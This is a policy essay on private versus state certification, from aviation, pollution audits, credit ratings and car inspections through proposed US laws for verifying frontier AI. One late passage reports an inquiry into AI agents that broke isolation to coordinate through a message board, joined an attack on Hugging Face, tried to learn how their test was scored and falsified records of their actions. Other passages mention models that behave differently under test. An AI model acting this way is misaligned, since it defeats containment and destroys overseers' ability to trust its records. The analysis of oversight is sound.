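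The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, stresses concealment by Boeing, while the international team says more about scattered documents and too few experienced engineers. Republicans on the committee called the House report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Both explanations are probably right. A company can hide a dangerous change much more easily when nobody at the regulator is responsible for understanding the whole system.

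The same thing could happen if a developer modifies an AI model late in testing. A government evaluator might hear about each change and still not realise that the changes together had made its earlier results useless.

FAA managers also overruled the agency's own engineers and sided with Boeing on several aircraft designs, including lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49 per cent of respondents expected the agency not to address safety concerns. Many thought senior leaders cared too much about industry's commercial goals.

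Fees don't explain this, because Boeing had no other American regulator to choose. Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote after a fatal crash, but the attitude seems to have survived. In 2012 Congress told the agency to work with industry on problems in certification, and the FAA responded partly by delegating more certification work to manufacturers. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a profit-making company always to judge its own compliance correctly.

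### The 2020 reform law and delegation since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Before the FAA delegates a safety assessment, it must check the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. This rule would have forced the agency to examine Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds.

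The law kept the basic arrangement. It also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought managers could still punish the FAA's representatives, for example through decisions about their pay.

Since the crashes, the FAA has taken back some of Boeing's certification authority and later returned part of it. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which clear each finished aircraft to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years, starting in June. In late September it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft of both types again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This gives the FAA a regular chance to compare Boeing's inspections with its own, which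 it lacked when it delegated most of the work on MCAS.

### Recalls, groundings and hearings

State certifiers, like private ones, relied on the manufacturer's information. Cutter's regulators saw selected records, and the FAA saw incomplete descriptions of MCAS, much as TÜV Rheinland saw a factory that PIP had prepared for its visit. The agencies also had too few experts to notice what was missing. Political pressure on a state agency can also be harder to resist than a client's pressure on a private certifier. Officials who regarded a new AI model as vital to national security could press their own laboratory to approve it, much as public demand for a vaccine put pressure on the government's laboratory in 1955.

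But state agencies could do more than private certifiers once they recognised the danger. The Public Health Service got Cutter's vaccine off the market two days after the first report, and its disease surveillance unit helped establish which vaccine was responsible. UL had no such power over the Federal Pacific circuit breakers already in people's homes.

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX but was slow to use it. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. Passengers were safer because several governments could make that decision, and not all of them had an interest in Boeing's success. If a single national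 laboratory certified frontier AI, there would be no other regulator to act when it was slow.

Public agencies also had to explain themselves. The Public Health Service published an account of its mistakes within two months of the first Cutter cases. After the Boeing crashes, the House committee held five hearings, interviewed two dozen people and obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including internal emails that Boeing probably would not have released voluntarily. Private certifiers have faced similar scrutiny, but usually only after a court or a public inquiry forced them to hand over their files.

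Elected politicians can weaken an agency as well as correct it. The FAA had excused the 737 MAX from having a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, partly because Boeing said it would cost too much. The 2020 law required such a system on any airliner certified after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the 737 MAX by then, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

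## Experiments on auditors who are chosen and paid by the firms they check

Public inquiries study certifiers that failed, and nobody investigates the thousands of ships, dams and fire tests that private certifiers judged correctly. The PIP, Brumadinho and Grenfell cases therefore cannot show how often a paying client gets a false certificate. Measuring this rate requires a large sample of ordinary audits and an independent way to check them. Four economists had both in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

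### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting factories to send the pollution regulator an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

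Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new audit rules in 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers drew each assigned plant's auditor by lot, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.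 In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also visited a sample of the plants that had chosen their own auditors, without warning those auditors or telling the regulator what they found. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found 59 per cent of them above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

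| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them at random than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement was not simply due to better firms joining the new scheme.

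About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. This is a bigger difference than it may sound, because pollution varied so much between plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit. However, a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Air pollution hardly changed under the new rules.

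The number of plants within the limits did not rise much either. The worst polluters cut their pollution, while the rest carried on much as before. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave only heavy polluters much to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

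### Which part of the package worked

The four changes came together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The jump looks like an effect of the pay, but every auditor in the scheme got the new terms at the same time, so this part was not a proper experiment. Weaker evidence suggests that rechecks mattered too. After the colleges had visited an audit firm's ordinary clients, the firm's reports on such clients became more accurate.

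The parts of the Gujarat reform also seem to depend on one another. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. Rechecks would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency, and a randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the work. The Gujarat results therefore aren't evidence that a scheme will work if it pays auditors from a common fund but lets clients choose them.

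The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the rechecking staff might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the reform costs $1,300 a plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, although the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment elsewhere, but an Italian reform came close. Mayors chose the auditors of their own towns' accounts until 2011, when an austerity law introduced random selection. The law's other measures applied at once, but each town kept its auditor until the auditor's term ended, as Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with towns that were still waiting.

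*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that the towns that switched to randomly assigned auditors ran better surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. The gains were largest where mayors had been most likely to have a compliant auditor. They were also larger where the new auditor had more expertise, so random assignment may be less effective if it replaces a knowledgeable auditor with an ignorant one. The study measures towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the audits, so its evidence is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat. But it suggests that random assignment can achieve a good deal without a second team rechecking the audits.

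India has since adopted random assignment nationally in its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, under which certified auditors are meant to supplement state inspections, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The rules also let companies hire these auditors directly for some work, so an auditor may still have a reason to please a company it is assigned to audit. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in transparency and in who holds authority, which could undermine the auditors' credibility.

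### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to buy these ratings from rating agencies. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

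*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The rise saved a typical issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year at the time. According to the published version, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. In those cases, either S&P or the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

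This is good evidence that payment affects leniency, since a general change in the economy should have moved Moody's ratings as well. It does not show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. Investors also have interests of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which raters favoured their investor clients' positions, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the bias.

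In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but argues that ending issuers' payments would not be enough to make ratings accurate. That seems right, because an agency with no reason to flatter its client may still have no reason to work hard. This is presumably why the Gujarat scheme also paid auditors for accuracy.

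### More certifiers, easier grades

Ball and others hope that competition between private AI certifiers will raise standards. Officials and investors once hoped competition would do the same for credit ratings, and the growth of a third agency, Fitch, into a serious rival tested that idea. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the established agencies' ratings rose by as much as if about one firm in five had been upgraded one step, such as from A− to A. With stricter controls, the estimate was about one in nine. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. By one estimate, firms that S&P rated as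 speculative were 7.7 times as likely as those it rated as safe to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the value of a good reputation. An agency turns down easy income now to protect its future profits, and a new rival reduces those profits. Investors are also slow to discover a bad rating, because many bonds fall due ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them. Certifier shopping explains less here, since S&P and Moody's rated almost all public American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

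Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They re-examined Fitch's growth and found no link with ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's rated governments' debt higher after competition from Fitch increased, but lower after competition from DBRS, a smaller agency, increased. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings. An earlier study that Becker and Milbourn cite concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at S&P and Moody's between 1997 and 2002.

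Reputation may work better where mistakes show quickly and the people who use the assessments pay for them. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found that competition was beneficial among stock analysts, whose forecasts the market tests within months and whose income comes indirectly from investors. Even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat more, but this evidently didn't keep the others honest.

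Car inspections provide much more data. New York licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. They also want the driver's repair business, and a driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations and found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93 per cent. Because so few cars fail, that increase means garages passed roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed.

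Two details suggest that the extra passes were false. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which the rules made easier to pass by erasing fault codes just before the test. New York did police the stations, and in 2010 it audited every one at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

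A newer study from Chile, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), found a much larger effect using 15 million inspections of older cars. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half the areas have only one. Between 2013 and 2024 it let additional firms into 13 areas. The existing stations' pass rate for emissions rose from about 90 to 95 per cent, which halved the share of cars they rejected. Part of the rise came at least six months before the competitor opened, when firms already knew it was coming.

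The change was largest when a firm that had faced no competition gained its first competitor, and later entrants added little. This may explain why the effect in New York looked so small, since most of the damage would have happened before Bennett and colleagues began measuring. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they also found almost no effect, despite other signs of cheating there.

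A station with no competitors might reject too many cars, so its lower pass rate doesn't prove that it is honest. Barahona and colleagues respond that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent after a competitor arrived. That seems like a large increase if the result changed for one older car in twenty, and research in California found that repairing cars that had failed had no measurable effect on air quality. The pass rates are probably more reliable than the pollution estimate, and they fit older evidence from California, where state officials failed cars more than twice as often as private garages did.

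Drivers in Chile pay for the inspection whether or not the station has a rival, so the change in pass rates must come from their freedom to choose another station. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend giving each area to a single firm, chosen by public tender, so that firms don't compete for individual drivers. They found little sign that this would worsen service, though inspections might take longer. If a monopoly is politically impossible, they recommend assigning each driver to a station and taxing drivers who switch.

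### What carries over to frontier AI

Assigning certifiers at random and paying them from pooled fees, which is similar to what Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI, should work even with a handful of clients. Even if three certifiers serve four developers and soon know them all, a certifier that fails a developer this year will be as likely to be assigned to it next year as one that passes it, so it need not fear losing the work. This holds only if the developer has no other way to reward the certifier, such as jobs for its staff or consulting contracts like those Vale gave TÜV SÜD.

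Holding a new lottery every year could waste a lot of effort, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. The Italian results also suggest admitting only competent evaluators to the lottery. Only two or three might qualify to test for biological risk, and the lottery would then do little more than rotate the work among them.

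Rechecks would be harder to copy. The researchers in Gujarat could compare more than a thousand pairs of readings, enough to reveal a pattern of dishonesty even though pollution varies from day to day. If a certifier evaluated ten models a year and went easy on one, rechecking two of the ten would miss that one four times out of five. A regulator would have to repeat most of the important evaluations to be confident of catching the lenient one, and that would require something close to its own laboratory.

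The rechecks in Gujarat also measured something with a true value, so two competent chemists who sampled the same wastewater with the same method should get about the same answer. Two competent, honest teams testing an AI model for biological risk could disagree simply because one spent longer trying to defeat its safeguards. Paying evaluators to match the recheck could even do harm, because it would give them a reason to avoid unusual tests and report whatever they expected the second team to find.

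Some of an AI evaluator's work has a right answer. A second team can rerun a recorded test, mark the saved answers again, or confirm that the evaluator tested the version on sale. These checks would catch invented or misreported results, but not a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

If a second team gets dangerous instructions out of a model whose safeguards the certifier approved, the certifier missed something, whatever method it used. If the second team fails, that is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work. A regulator could therefore pay outside teams for each weakness they find in a certified model, which would give them a financial reason to prove the certifier wrong.

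The vehicle studies also show how much depends on the inspector's discretion. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Inspectors could stop or repeat any test that they thought did not reflect a car's true emissions. This protects drivers from unfair failures, but Pierce and Snyder point out that it also lets an inspector keep testing a borderline car until it passes. An AI evaluator can likewise keep retesting a borderline model until it passes, unless someone else sets the number of attempts beforehand and requires the evaluator to report them all.

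## Licensed private verifiers for frontier AI

Advocates of private verifiers for frontier AI disagree about how much verifiers should compete. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball expect rival verifiers to find better methods than an agency would, while Brundage and colleagues care more about giving specialist auditors deep access to the companies.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body closer to a monopoly. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Frontier developers would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could also coordinate an industry-wide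 slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Competing verifiers could hardly do that, because a developer that paused alone would lose ground to its rivals.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likens his proposed agency to the FAA.

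A single standards body would prevent certifier shopping, and evidence from Chile's vehicle inspections suggests that this would be a substantial benefit. But the developers would still pay for the body as a group, and would presumably supply many of its experts. It might be slow to adopt a rule that all its members disliked, as the classification societies were slow to tighten tanker surveys before the Prestige sank.

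A state that licenses several competing verifiers has to notice when one of them is too lenient. Gabriel Weil argues in AI Frontiers that a government able to do this would have lost much of its reason to outsource the work. He is partly right, because the government would still need experts who could repeat the important tests. Without them, it might supervise AI verifiers as weakly as UKAS supervised the BRE. But reviewing another team's evaluation critically takes fewer people than carrying it out, so licensing would save the government some staff.

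### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for licensed verifiers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

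The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Each tier of developer has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
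| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in 36 months | Hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

The annual auditor would check whether a company had kept its promises, and the IVO would check whether those promises were adequate. The bill does not explicitly require the IVO to test models itself, though the IVO would have the access to do so and must propose benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. Unless the regulations required independent tests, an IVO might do little more than review the developer's results, an approach that went badly for UL with Federal Pacific.

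An IVO would assess whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. To count, the incident must be one to which the model materially contributed by helping someone develop a weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk.

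This standard could permit serious danger. Suppose a model is worth $200 billion a year to its users and has a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. Most of the people at risk would not share in the profits. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, probably using the developer's forecasts. At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD had to justify departing from a recognised safety factor of 1.3, but this bill sets no such number for an IVO.

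### Licences, access and fees

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, including minimum requirements for assessments. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, explain how it would test for problems and correct them, and list its experts' qualifications. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding every part of its plan adequate.

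Developers would then have up to a year after the first IVO with room for a client is licensed. Since an IVO must report at least every six months, the first report could arrive two years or more after the bill became law.

The IVO would have a right to see unredacted records, use the developer's systems and interview the developer's staff when its work reasonably required it. The developer could impose security measures to protect trade secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records, an omission that an IVO with these powers would find much harder to justify.

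The rules on losing a licence are also strong. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO's plan was misleading, if its methods have become obsolete, or if it has lost its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers therefore have a good reason to record in writing any weaknesses they find. The threat of revocation would be weaker if the country had too few IVOs to lose one.

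Under the bill, the developer "shall retain" an IVO, which leaves the choice of IVO to the developer. For the annual compliance audit, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs has no such rule about fees. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest for IVOs and could include a ban on such fees, but the developer could still shop around for a lenient one.

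### One adverse report and one emergency

If an IVO finds that amateurs can easily bypass a model's safeguards against helping them make a biological weapon, it sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer so has no official chance to negotiate the wording first, as Celotex tried to do when it asked BRE to remove a photograph.

By day 14 the developer must tell the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about the problem. The IVO must then give a signed opinion on whether these steps are enough, within seven days and no later than day 21. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

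If the IVO considers the fixes inadequate, the bill itself does not require the developer to do more. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action becomes compulsory, so they might close this gap. Otherwise, a developer could file every document on time and keep selling the model, although the report would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit by anyone the model later harmed.

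If the IVO thinks the weak safeguards pose a risk of imminent catastrophe, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO cannot stop the model, but the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgment. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time.

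This provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to make a written finding and issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. Breaking either order can cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully can bring up to ten years in prison.

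The Secretary can act without a referral and can also ignore one. The Commerce Department would be regulating an industry while also promoting American business, and Congress ended a similar combination of duties at the FAA in 1996. An IVO might also hesitate to use the word "imminent" about a client, because "inadequate" would cause much less trouble.

Unlike ships and aircraft, new models would not need a certificate before release. A company could launch a model in March and wait for the IVO's next regular report in June, unless the Under Secretary ordered one sooner or the IVO found that its earlier conclusions no longer held. The bill would, however, end the kind of informal approval that Ball complained about, because no federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Secretary's orders.

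The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone whose business or home was destroyed could not sue the IVO. Small testing firms might refuse the work without some protection. But RINA paid €30 million after the Erika sank, whereas an equally careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation. Victims would have to rely on the Under Secretary to catch the carelessness.

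### California's voluntary scheme

California's legislature passed an amended version of SB 813, its bill on IVOs, on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Weil had written that July that the bill had failed, and that it would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. The bill had changed a great deal since an early draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. Under that draft, the state's attorney general would have designated the private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

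The final law has no such presumption. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if a model harms someone, the court can consider an audit that met a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case. A victim could still argue that the auditor had missed an obvious danger. Weil feared that a liability shield would encourage developers to do only what earned it, but this objection no longer applies to California's law.

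The scheme is voluntary, so developers can release a model without hiring an IVO. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and when they lose their status. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

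An independent verification organization (IVO) can accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", provided the fee does not depend on the result. The company could still look for a more lenient auditor the following year. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants builders, testers and standard-setters to be separate, was behind the bill (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). The law partly achieves that separation, but auditors still propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply.

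IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year, mainly on their methods, funding and governance, but they do not have to publish what they found at each company. A lenient IVO could therefore describe excellent methods without the public learning that it had never failed a client. California's law creates nothing similar to the Paris MoU's detention records, which give insurers at least a rough way to compare classification societies.

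*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first such law in the United States. Connecticut had enacted a pilot that spring, so the claim depends on how such a law is defined. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations for several years. Their certificates would help companies defend themselves in court but would not protect them completely. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

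The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not SB 813, as examples of what the Act targets. A voluntary scheme would probably still be allowed, because it doesn't impose a duty on anyone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company that trains frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should make sure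 the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will largely write the rules their auditors will apply to them.

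The accord does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not say who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that had designed its controls, or limit the audit to its safest products. Desai's own company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. Brazil did define an independent auditor, and TÜV SÜD met that definition while earning far more from Vale as a consultant.

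### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 showed how much a developer's cooperation can both help and limit an outside evaluator. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company.

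They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the automated test was scoring them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. An AI auditor may have to consider whether the product itself has altered the evidence, whereas at PIP the staff had to hide it from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors.

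According to The Decoder, METR had also said in July that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or the agents' attack on the company's own computers.

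OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. It later invited the team back twice and provided a much fuller set after METR pointed out what was missing. The additional access changed the team's understanding of events, but OpenAI could have refused it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a legal right to such records, and the Under Secretary could order a special assessment after a serious incident, so the company would not decide alone what investigators could examine.

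METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. That is roughly $67,000 for each day on site, which few nonprofits could afford for long. SB 813's payment rule does not mention free computing, although California's agency could treat it as a conflict of interest.

The investigators had little choice but to use AI, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the same family as the models in the attack and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR found that the model made mistakes in its analysis and tended to adopt the attacking agents' point of view. The team saw no sign that it had lied, but could not rule this out. An auditor would be safer using another company's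 model, but would then be sending one developer's confidential records to a rival's system.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to say whether an omission mattered, and stated that none did except where the report noted it. METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

METR acknowledged that this put it under pressure, because its work depends on good relations with AI companies and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing the report, although it stood by its conclusions. A right of access would reduce that pressure more than a ban on fees would.

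### Taking the hiring away from developers

The pooled fund and independent administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose would fit the FRONTIER Act fairly easily. Congress would have to require each developer to accept and pay for an assigned IVO instead of hiring its own. The fund could also pay for computing, so a verifier would not need to ask a developer for $400,000 of credits. But the administrator would be a tempting target for lobbying, and would need to be at least as independent as the verifiers.

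Weil would use compulsory liability insurance instead. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which requires much knowledge of AI. Policies would normally last a year and cover the whole company. A major training run, or a decision to release a model's weights to the public, would prompt the insurer to reconsider the terms. The insurer would charge more when it could not tell how dangerous a model was, so a developer could save money by being open with the insurer.

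An insurer has a reason to care about people who never bought its client's product if the law makes the client pay for their injuries. American car insurers fund a crash-testing institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. A lenient insurer might win customers for a while, but unlike a lenient auditor, it would pay for the accidents that followed.

No insurer could pay for the worst AI catastrophes. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion, and the developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $10 million, so the premium would reflect 1 per cent of the expected damage. If the insurer went bankrupt before paying in full, the share would be smaller still.

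Weil accepts this limit and suggests ways to partly overcome it. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damage from a catastrophe that any of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, which would give them a reason to watch one another. The government could also share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism insurance. Courts could award heavy damages after near misses, so that developers paid for risking a catastrophe even when none occurred.

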